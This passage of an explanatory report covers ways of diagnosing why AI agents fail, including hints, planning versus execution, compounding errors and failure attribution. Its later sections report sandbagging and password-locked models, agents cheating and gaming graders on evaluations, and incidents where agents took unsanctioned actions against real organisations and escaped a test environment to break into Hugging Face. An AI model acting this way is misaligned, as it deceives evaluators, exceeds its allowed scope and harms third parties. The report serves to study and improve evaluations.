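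The ratios at individual steps are more useful for diagnosis than their product. A step where none of the sampled messages helps is an obvious place to start. But the ratio doesn't distinguish planning errors from execution errors, because the expert may reject a message for pursuing the wrong file or for containing a faulty command. An evaluator could easily ask the expert to record the reason for each rejection.

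### Graded hints for faster training

Written hints need less expert time during the runs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), uses them to test whether agents can reproduce improvements in AI training. Its tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three.

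Each of the 19 tasks gives the agent the program behind one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the fraction of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

score = (old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record is 10 minutes, the new one is 8 and the agent reaches 9, it scores 0.5.

The hints describe the change in pseudocode (an outline of the code), in ordinary text or as a short paper. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five scaffolds and ran each combination of task and help three times. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table shows results with hints for one scaffold, which explores several versions of the program and sometimes returns to fix a broken one.

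| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% | 23% | 18% |
| Text | 17% | 7% | 16% | 14% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% | 16% | 19% |
| Pseudocode and text | 37% | 24% | 19% | 9% |
| All three | 46% | 41% | 26% | 20% |

All four models are from early 2025 or before, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do, but the pattern is still informative. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Without hints, it often left the program unchanged, while a hint led it to attempt complex changes that probably introduced bugs. With all three hints, it recovered 41% of the speed-up, so an evaluator who had tried only the text hint would have wrongly concluded that help was useless to this model.

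In the benchmark, pseudocode is level 1 and the short paper is level 3, but o3-mini gained most from pseudocode. A higher level therefore does not necessarily help more. Pseudocode is closest to the finished program, so it leaves less for the agent to work out, while a paper may explain an idea without making it easier to implement.

More information also failed to help with a record that uses FlexAttention, a software module that may have appeared after the training data of o3-mini and R1 ended. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models the FlexAttention documentation, o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%. Evidently, either missing facts were not the only problem or the models could not use the documentation.

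### SciCode and its background notes

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao et al., 2024) has 80 programming problems from scientific research, divided into 338 subproblems, and varies help in two ways. Evaluators can give a model background notes written by scientists, which explain the relevant theory and often the reasoning steps. They can also replace the model's solutions to earlier subproblems with correct ones, which is much like starting the model from a prepared state.

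When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to build on its own earlier code, it solved three of the 65 test problems (4.6%) without the notes and eight (12.3%) with them. GPT-4o went from one problem solved to six. Every model also solved a larger share of the subproblems with the notes, with gains of 4.5 to 10.8 percentage points.

Success on a subproblem generally rose with the number of correct earlier solutions the model saw, then declined after nine. Tian and colleagues suggest that long contexts may cause the decline. But a model can see nine earlier solutions only at the tenth subproblem or later, so the subproblems change along with the amount of help. Few problems are that long, and the median has three subproblems.

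By mid-2026, the strongest models had stalled at around 60% of subproblems. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SciCode-Verified*, traced much of this to defects in the benchmark. They found 263, of which 192 could cause a correct solution to fail, and these affected 58 of the 64 problems they kept. After corrections, twelve models solved between 69% and 92% of whole problems with the notes, up from 9–27%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 92.2%.

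Defects like these can hide a guidance gap. If a test rejects correct answers, an agent fails with or without help, and the task pulls the gap towards zero. On the corrected problems, the notes make a large difference:

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.6% | 90.6% | 25 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.8% | 78.1% | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.6% | 87.5% | 36 points |
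| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 78.1% | 32 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 40.6% | 68.8% | 28 points |

If we treat success as the product of two factors, what the notes supply and everything else, GPT-5.5 is limited mainly by the first. The notes raise its success rate to 91%, while fixing everything else would raise it only to 72%. For Opus 4.8, the figures are 78% and 74%, and with 64 problems that gap is too small to show which factor limits it more.

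Neither poor planning nor missing knowledge alone explains why the models needed the notes. Hu and colleagues examined 31 subproblems that at least two of three models solved only with the notes. Sometimes the models couldn't reconstruct a long derivation or had a specialised fact wrong. In one problem they replaced an unusual equation with the textbook version, even though the instructions contained the correct one. In another they chose the right method but made small errors, such as halving a step that was already a half-step. The notes supplied reasoning, facts, a reminder of the given equation and a check on the code.

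### The shape of the curve

Testing an agent at several levels of help can separate some of these effects if each level adds only one thing. The table shows invented results for agents A and B on the library task. Each level includes the help listed above it.

| Help | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal alone | 10% | 10% |
| Order of the steps, without facts about the files | 55% | 10% |
| The five questions | 70% | 15% |
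| Location of the fault in the conversion program | 75% | 40% |
| A repaired program | 80% | 75% |

The middle rows show that A improves most when it learns the order of the steps, while B improves only when the help makes the repair easier or completes it. This is much better evidence that A lacks a plan and B lacks a skill than the first and last rows alone, where the gaps are 70 and 65 points and the agents look almost the same. But it takes 100 runs per agent, with 20 at each level.

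The same task has to be run at every level of help. In a puzzle experiment by Sharma and colleagues, removing hints lowered the two models' scores by 23.5 and 26.3 points on puzzles with two or more hints, but by at most 4.8 points on puzzles with one. The second hint might matter most, or puzzle writers might add more hints to puzzles that people find hard. The larger drops also amount to only about four or five puzzles per model.

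A curve can also help with the floor effect. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models increasing amounts of help on maths and science questions, some so hard that smaller models almost never solved them. In one version, the model saw the beginning of a solution, and in another it saw the whole solution with some words hidden. The solutions left out the final answer.

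Average accuracy rose smoothly in both cases, even though success on a single problem can be as erratic as Fan and colleagues found. Revealing more words throughout the solution raised accuracy steadily, but revealing more from the beginning did little until most of the solution was visible. How much half a solution helps therefore depends on which words are revealed, so two agents' curves are comparable only if the hints are the same.

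More help had a similar effect to a larger model. In simplified form, van Adrichem and colleagues fit

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × scale + b × help + c

Scale is the logarithm of the model's size or training compute, and a, b and c are constants that the researchers estimate from the results. One more unit of help raises accuracy as much as b/a more units of scale. The full formula also allows for a minimum and a maximum accuracy.

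This lets evaluators use small models that score near zero to forecast how well larger ones will do without help. In one test, the researchers used models trained with at most a thousandth of the target model's compute, and a stronger model that had seen the solution helped them choose each word. The forecast came within 3 percentage points of the target's actual accuracy of 25.9%, while a forecast from unhinted scores alone was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the main comparison, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

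Forecasts from a single kind of written hint were less reliable and could badly mislead an evaluator. For targets with more than ten times the compute, forecasts were too low when based on hidden words and too high when based on partial solutions. Averaging the two worked well.

These experiments used questions that a model answers in one response. For agents, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the agent finish. This would start the agent from a series of prepared states, so the curve would not separate planning from execution.

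## Supplying the plan to test execution alone

An evaluator can take planning out of a test by giving the agent a complete plan and all the facts it needs. Any remaining failures are then failures of execution. Realistic tasks where the plan leaves nothing to decide are hard to find, so most of these experiments use arithmetic or puzzles.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary as the knowledge, so the model only has to look up and add. The evaluator can lengthen the task by adding turns or by giving more words per turn.

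With one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer, all but the smallest models got the first total right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. Their mistakes came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

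The models also became less accurate as a run went on. Sinha and colleagues count an update as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake does not by itself make later updates count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they edited the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

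Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, did not show this effect. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when they were right. This may be because of their training or because their thoughts from earlier turns are no longer in the record. A model without reasoning also did better when it was shown only its most recent turns, so a scaffold can remove part of this deficit. But that works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next turn.

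Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

### Small errors over many steps

These large differences can come from tiny differences in accuracy. As before, a model with accuracy p per step completes n steps with probability pⁿ if its errors are independent and it never corrects them. The longest task that it completes with probability s is therefore

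n = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Number of steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Cutting a model's error rate to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. By the same formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to one in about 540. Both would succeed at least 98% of the time on a task of ten additions, but on a task of 2,000, GPT-5 would succeed 81% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2%.

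On a long task, such errors can look like poor planning. Suppose an attack has 32 steps of 20 actions each, and an agent gets each action right 99.5% of the time but cannot recover from a mistake. It passes any one step in 90% of attempts when that step is tested alone, but completes the whole attack in only 4%. Errors in single actions account for the whole drop, so the agent's plan may be perfect, and changing it would not raise the 4%. But an evaluator who sees only the two success rates might conclude that the agent can do every step but can't put them in order.

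The evaluator can check this by giving the agent the order of the steps and testing short chains. If errors are independent, doubling the length of a chain squares the success rate, so the agent should complete two steps in a row 82% of the time and four steps 67% of the time. A steeper fall would suggest that the agent becomes less accurate as the run goes on, as the models with self-conditioning did.

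An execution error can also cause a planning error. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. In some of these, earlier mistakes had led the agent to write an illogical or overlong plan. An evaluator who labels these runs "planning failures" is correct but misses the earlier mistakes that caused the bad plan.

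### Giving a model the algorithm

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

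The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, solved small puzzles but almost none above a certain size. Shojaee and colleagues then added the standard algorithm to the prompt: move the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and move the smaller ones back on top. Success rates did not improve, and the models failed at about the same size as before.

This surprised Shojaee and colleagues because finding a solution should take more work than following one. They concluded that the models have trouble following logical steps. But we would also expect a guidance gap of zero from a model that already knows the algorithm, since the evaluator's plan would add nothing. On that reading, the models had a plan and failed to execute it, as in the running-total test.

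A second puzzle, Checker Jumping, is less informative. Red and blue checkers on a single line have to swap sides, and supplying an algorithm made no difference there either. But the algorithm is to try every legal move and backtrack from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution. This test therefore did not remove the need to plan.

Compounding errors can explain part of the sudden drop in success on the Tower of Hanoi. One more disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if the error rate per move is constant. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with eight disks and none with nine. A constant error rate of 0.7% per move would give about the same success rate for eight disks and about 3% for nine. At a 3% success rate, there is more than a 40% chance that 25 attempts all fail.

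A constant error rate does not explain all of these results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. The models also wrote shorter reasoning on the largest puzzles, despite having plenty of tokens left. They evidently approached long puzzles differently from the start.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment had measured how much the models could or would write. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the solution for at most 12 or 13 disks. One model had written that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long.

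This objection holds for the largest puzzles but not for the main result. Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well within the limit. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks and noted that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Stopping early would leave a model's list of moves unfinished, but it would not cause an illegal move partway through. When *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, no answer was cut off.

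Lawsen also asked models to write a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. In a small number of trials, they did so with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. This test covers another cell of the two-by-two design, in which the model supplies the method and a computer carries it out.

| Tower of Hanoi | Model makes the moves | Computer makes the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplies the method | Almost no success beyond about 8 disks | Very high success with 15 disks |
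| Evaluator supplies the method | Almost no success beyond about the same size | Certain success, without a model |

The table clearly suggests that execution is the limiting factor, but its cells come from different experiments, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model that both teams name. A model may also have memorised the program, which is a common textbook example. If so, it still knows a correct method, but its success doesn't show that it could devise one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

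Lawsen's other objection concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' failures on these unsolvable puzzles, but later excluded them. Most of their models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. Small errors can't explain that, because a model with 95% accuracy per move would still succeed 57% of the time. More likely, the models could not find a legal sequence of moves, but nobody gave them one to test whether they could follow it.

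Gemini 2.5 Pro later did much better. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested it only on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. It reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, and had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two. It did worst with four or five pairs in a boat for three. These puzzles need far fewer moves but have few workable routes, so this model's difficulty was finding a route rather than making many moves.

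### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi in short stages, each starting from the current position. This removed any problem with answer length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning. Each prompt gave the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for only one move. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one move was three votes ahead of any other. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error.

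If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the system picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With 99.9% accuracy per vote and a lead of three, the system makes about one error in a billion moves and completes the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. Without voting, its chance of success would be practically zero.

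The models tended to produce the same strategy when Meyerson and colleagues did not provide it, so the scaffold removed most of the execution deficit without a better model or a better plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure in short stages is harder to explain because its prompts did not include the strategy and it had no votes to correct its errors. Either omission could have caused the failure.

Voting works only if the model does not keep making the same mistake. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models an optimal strategy for the puzzle Checker Jumping, in the form of a rule for choosing a safe move at every position. The models made almost no errors on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. With 12 checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle one move at a time. Voting raised its success rate to 16%, and a method that also has the model look several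 moves ahead raised it to 56%.

These hard moves also make an average error rate misleading. Suppose a model always gets 166 of the 168 moves in such a puzzle right, but gets each of the other two right only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is 98.9%, which would imply a 16% success rate if all moves were equally hard. The true rate is 1%. When errors are independent, differences in difficulty between steps make success on the whole task less likely than the average accuracy suggests.

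Pushkin and Abbé separated choosing a move from updating the board. In Checker Jumping, o4-mini mostly chose the right move and then wrote down the wrong board, often by leaving a checker out of a long row of the same colour. On the Tower of Hanoi, it more often chose the wrong disk or peg. The prompt contained the strategy, so these were errors in applying a plan the model already had.

Their results also show that testing a model from a prepared state can underestimate its ability. GPT-5.2 got the hardest move of one puzzle right in about half of its attempts when it started at that move, but in nearly all attempts when it started two moves earlier and worked its way there.

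### Swapping planners and executors

Office, web and robotics tasks usually don't have exact solutions the way puzzles do. Researchers have therefore split the agents for these tasks into a planner and an executor and changed one or both.

*Alpha* (2026) compares a language model and a script as planners for a robot arm while evaluators introduce faults. Each planner directed 75 matched runs. The robot succeeded in 64% of runs with the script and 44% with the language model. The whole difference, which could look like a planning deficit, came from 15 pairs of runs in which the fault was a corrupted plan. The robot succeeded in all 15 with the script and in none with the language model. In the other 60 pairs, the result was always the same with either planner, and the success rate was 55%.

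Supplying a plan therefore did not help when the robot's movements or perception were at fault. *Alpha* concludes that the language model has no reasoning deficit under these conditions. That is a little too strong, since 60 pairs without a difference are still consistent with a true gap of up to about six points.

Dong and colleagues found almost the opposite on office, banking and travel tasks. If we treat Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agent under test, their swaps cover three of the four conditions in the two-by-two design, though they use stronger models instead of perfect help.

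| Study | Planner | Executor | Cell | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpha*, corrupted plans excluded | Language model | Robot | Own plan, own execution | 55% |
| *Alpha*, corrupted plans excluded | Script | Robot | Supplied plan, own execution | 55% |
| Dong and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Own plan, own execution | about 30% |
| Dong and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Better plan, own execution | around 50% |
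| Dong and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own plan, better execution | about 30% |

Planning seems to limit performance more than execution does here, but the comparison is uneven because the new planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the new executor was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. To find out which deficit matters more, an evaluator should use the same stronger model in both roles.

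*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) improved web agents by training both a planner and an executor. An ordinary model completed 9.85% of the tasks in WebArena-Lite, which take place on realistic websites. Dividing the work between a planner and an executor, without training either, raised this to 14.21%. The trained system reached 57.58%.

Most of that gain can't count as evidence of a planning deficit, because Erdogan and colleagues trained the executor as well as the planner, and the planner also rewrites the plan after every action. Neither untrained system received an outside plan, so both belong in the cell where the agent plans and executes for itself. The smaller rise from 9.85% to 14.21% therefore shows only that separating planning from execution helped.

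Erdogan and colleagues' training method also shows that a plan depends on facts about the website. When a model wrote plans without having seen the websites, the plans often did not match how the tasks have to be done there. They instead gave a model successful runs and had it infer a plan from each one. An agent that writes a bad plan for an unfamiliar website may be able to plan well once it knows what the pages contain.

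The effect of a plan also depends on which model executes it. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three models in every combination of planner and executor on web tasks. Pairs of different models generally did better than one model in both roles. This could happen if success were simply planning ability times execution ability and the better planners were the worse executors. The format of the plan mattered too. GPT-4.1 mini generally executed narrative plans well, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of its best results with pseudocode when it both planned and executed.

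*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* also found no single best kind of plan. Searching among alternatives worked best on household tasks, and breaking the goal into smaller goals worked best on software repairs. A low success rate with one supplied plan may therefore mean that the plan was the wrong kind for that executor or task.

### The same work with and without instructions

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) includes two versions of each of 341 office workflows. In the explicit version, the agent gets a list of steps. For cleaning up a set of expenses, for example, the steps are to open the right list, filter it by a given code, and delete entries with duplicate descriptions. In the implicit version, the agent gets a ticket that refers it to the company's knowledge base for the rules on managing expenses.

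In the implicit version, the agent must make its own plan, but it must also find an article and remember what it read. An agent that fails only this version may plan well but never have opened the article. The evaluator could test this by pasting the article into the ticket, which would give the agent the facts but still leave it to work out the steps.

The explicit version does not remove all planning either. In 66 of the workflows, the agent still has to solve a problem that the list of steps does not solve, such as scheduling work within a time limit. An evaluator should therefore report these workflows separately from those where the list leaves only execution.

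Most of an earlier set of 33 tasks reappear as parts of the workflows, so an agent's results on them can help locate its failures. If an agent can do the parts but fails the explicit version, it probably makes errors over the longer task or loses track of details. If it does well on the explicit version and badly on the implicit one, it lacks the plan or the information. Boisvert and colleagues found the workflows fairly easy for people but very hard for the agents of 2024, so those agents may have scored too low on both versions for a difference to show.

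### Why the results differ

The findings about planning and execution conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks require different amounts of planning. Keeping a running total requires no planning, so every failure is an execution failure. The planner in the office tasks had much more to do, so it could fail in many more ways. In OpenAI's online shop scenario, both planning and execution held the models back.

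Newer models have changed some of the results. Self-conditioning affected models that answered without reasoning, and most leading agents now reason before they act. GPT-5.2, even with little reasoning, solved the 323-move version of Checker Jumping, with 17 checkers of each colour, in 80% of runs when Pushkin and Abbé used their look-ahead method. But it still usually got some hard moves wrong on its own, so the errors of more capable models are not necessarily spread evenly. GPT-5.2 is also well behind the GPT-6 models now in use.

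Errors are less damaging in most agent tasks than in these puzzles. An agent that types a faulty command usually sees an error message and can try again, whereas a model that adds a wrong number gets no warning, and the total stays wrong. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 5 completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, which implies an average success rate of about 99.3% per step. It could have made many mistakes within each step and still reached that rate, as long as it noticed and corrected them.

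## Other causes of failure, and what a diagnosis implies for risk

An agent may also fail for reasons that have little to do with its plan or skills. In the library task, it might work out that heating cost £8,220 but never submit the answer. *ProbeAgent* (2026) collected 1,244 explained failures of agents in 347 test environments. In some of these, agents planned an action without carrying it out, kept researching without delivering a file, or treated a transfer to a human as the end of the job. An evaluator who looks only for missing plans and skills will misdiagnose such runs.

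### Six other causes

The table shows how six other causes would usually appear in the two measures.

| Cause | Milestone scores | Guidance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up early | Runs end with much of the budget unused | Often large, because each question tells the agent that there is more to do |
| Refusal | Zero, or a sudden stop where the task begins to look harmful | None if the agent refuses either way, but help can make a task look more or less harmful |
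| Wrong tool format | Low at every milestone that needs the tool | Small, unless the help includes working commands |
| Lost context | Conditional pass rates fall late in the run | Large if the questions repeat facts that the agent has lost |
| Broken environment | Every agent stops at the same milestone | None, unless the help gets around the fault |
| Deliberate underperformance | Any pattern | Any size |

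Giving up and losing context are therefore easy to mistake for poor planning. Refusals, format errors and broken environments look more like missing skills.

The earlier model can include these causes. Let w be the probability that none of them stops a run. Then

unguided success rate = w without help × q × s

guided success rate = w with help × s

Suppose the invented agent G, which succeeds in 15% of unguided runs and 50% of guided ones, starts refusing 90% of the time in both conditions. Its success rates fall to 1.5% and 5%, and the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 3.5. Because 1.5% is more than the square of 5%, the rule for finding the binding limit now wrongly gives execution, although G is still worse at planning.

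The error is larger when help changes w. Suppose agent K finds a workable plan 90% of the time and executes it correctly 80% of the time, but gives up in half of its unguided runs and none of its guided ones. It succeeds in 36% of runs without help and 80% with help, so an evaluator would put q at 0.45 and blame planning. But a perfect plan would raise K's unguided success rate only to 40% if it kept giving up as often, while persistence alone would raise it to 72%. The evaluator can check for this by telling the agent its remaining budget and that the task is solvable, without suggesting how to solve it. To check for lost context, the evaluator can repeat the goal and the agent's own findings without suggesting a next step.

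If 35% of the tasks in a test are impossible, a 30-point gap on the other tasks shrinks to 19.5 points over the whole test. A person can check that a task is solvable, but an agent may still run into problems that a person doesn't, such as a website that blocks visitors who behave like bots.

Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to detect, because a model that hides an ability can fail at any milestone and ignore any hint. METR, an evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, suggests in its 2024 guidelines that evaluators test their own procedure on a "password-locked" model, which has learned to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out an ability that they know is there, a zero from any other model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Success on the password-locked model doesn't make a zero strong evidence, since another model might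 hide an ability in a way that the procedure misses.

### Which failures to fix first

METR's guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, since a user or someone who stole the model might do that work.

| Type of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on almost any task | Refusals, simple formatting errors, software bugs, giving up with plenty of tokens left | Fixes it, even during the final test |
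| Real: there is no obvious fix | Forgetting the goal, struggling to use earlier information, lacking expertise | Tries to fix it on practice tasks and counts what remains as failure |
| Trade-off: a fix for one kind of task may harm another | Dropping an approach too soon or too late, summaries that omit details | Chooses either treatment |

The same symptom can belong to any of these types. When an agent loses track of an instruction, the failure is spurious if a bug cut off the prompt, a trade-off if the agent's own summary left the instruction out, and real if the model had the instruction in its context but could not use it. These cases can't be told apart by milestone score, so someone has to read the record of the run.

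Whether a failure is spurious or real also depends on whether the agent's errors consistently go in one direction. If an agent always assumes a task should be easy and stops when it isn't, the failure is spurious, because one correction would cover every case. The failure is real if the agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use. For a failure of this kind to count as spurious, METR also requires that an attentive person without expertise in the subject could notice and correct it.

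Under the guidelines, a failure is spurious if general advice in every prompt would fix it, and real if the agent needs a hint specific to the task. By that standard, a plan for one task can reveal a real deficit, but only after the evaluator has removed the spurious failures from both guided and unguided runs. Otherwise the plan may seem to reveal a real deficit when general advice would have fixed the failure.

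METR allows evaluators to handle spurious failures in the final test by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, patching it and letting the run continue, or counting the run as a success. Counting the run as a success is reasonable for a cautious upper estimate of a dangerous ability but is a poor choice for diagnosis, because an agent that refuses at the second milestone might have failed at the fourth anyway.

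METR describes all this as informed guesswork. When it wrote the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the types are distinct in practice.

### Finding the decisive error

Reading records is slow. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* is a case study of 6,390 records, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages of text. It found refusals, faults in tool use, and failures characteristic of particular models. Researchers have tried to automate failure attribution, the part of this work that identifies the step that caused a failure and, where several agents work together, the agent responsible.

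In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs. They call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they look for the earliest decisive error. In the library task, this would be the faulty repair that drops the heading from the table.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, nearly half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. The best automated methods correctly identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time.

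Newer methods do much better on the same runs. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model maps how each step uses the results of earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. But long runs remain difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which the decisive error typically comes 48 steps before the end.

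| Test set | Average steps per run | Best exact-step accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 22 | 52.7% | DeFA |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | about 8 in the full set | 80.3% | DeFA |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 24.1% | The LongRCA team's own |

These sets differ in more than length. The errors in Who&When Pro are artificial, the tasks are different, and the two methods used different models. Even so, a run of The Last Ones, which can use 100 million tokens, is more like the runs in the bottom row than those in the other two rows.

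People also disagree about where a long run failed. When two annotators labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts settled the disagreements, but an automated method can hardly be expected to match labels that careful readers often miss.

The cause of an error is harder to identify than its position. With the same model that found 80.3% of the steps in Who&When Pro, DeFA named the right kind of error in only 41.0% of runs. Human readers also find the cause harder to identify. On one set of coding runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), agreement was 66.7% for the critical step but 52.4% for the category of error, although there are far fewer categories than steps. Both figures overstate agreement because they exclude the 24 runs, out of 110, in which no two of the three annotators chose the same step. Evaluators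 should therefore be cautious about counts of "planning failures" that come only from reading records.

A stronger test is to correct the suspected step and let the agent continue. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) did this for 30 of its 102 failed coding runs, and all 30 then succeeded, so the annotators had evidently found steps that mattered. If the sample is representative, the true success rate is at least 88%.

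But the correction could be a better diagnosis of the bug, a better plan or better code, so the resumed run is a guided run with help at a single point. It needs a control in which the agent resumes from the same point without the correction, because some agents would succeed on a second try. The failures were probably simpler than most, since Wang and colleagues kept only runs that failed exactly one test of the finished program.

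### Success without the intended ability

An agent can also get credit for an ability it hasn't shown. Suppose the evaluator accidentally leaves the answer key in the library folder, and an agent finds it and submits £8,220, passing the last milestone without producing the table. An honest shortcut could give the same milestone results, so the evaluator has to read the record to find out what happened. If nobody does, the agent's small guidance gap looks like good planning.

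CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring. CAISI found both in its logs, including cases where models looked up published answers to capture-the-flag tasks. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study tried to cheat on such tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's definition of cheating, which CyberScoop quotes, covers any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. Some of these attempts might be impressive hacking, but they don't show that the model has the ability the task was meant to test.

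In July 2026, such behaviour affected real systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber test with internet access. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In some runs, an error in the test prompt contributed to the behavior by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, because agents sometimes did the same thing when they had the instructions they needed.

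The second incident was much larger. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits, when agents left the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) initially said the agents were after test solutions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the main motive seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat.

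Both incidents undermine assumptions behind the methods for diagnosing failures. Confidence intervals and pass@k are usually calculated as if runs were independent, but about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged messages, and some agents in AISI's test reused what others had left. An agent that reuses another's work starts from a prepared state that nobody intended or recorded.

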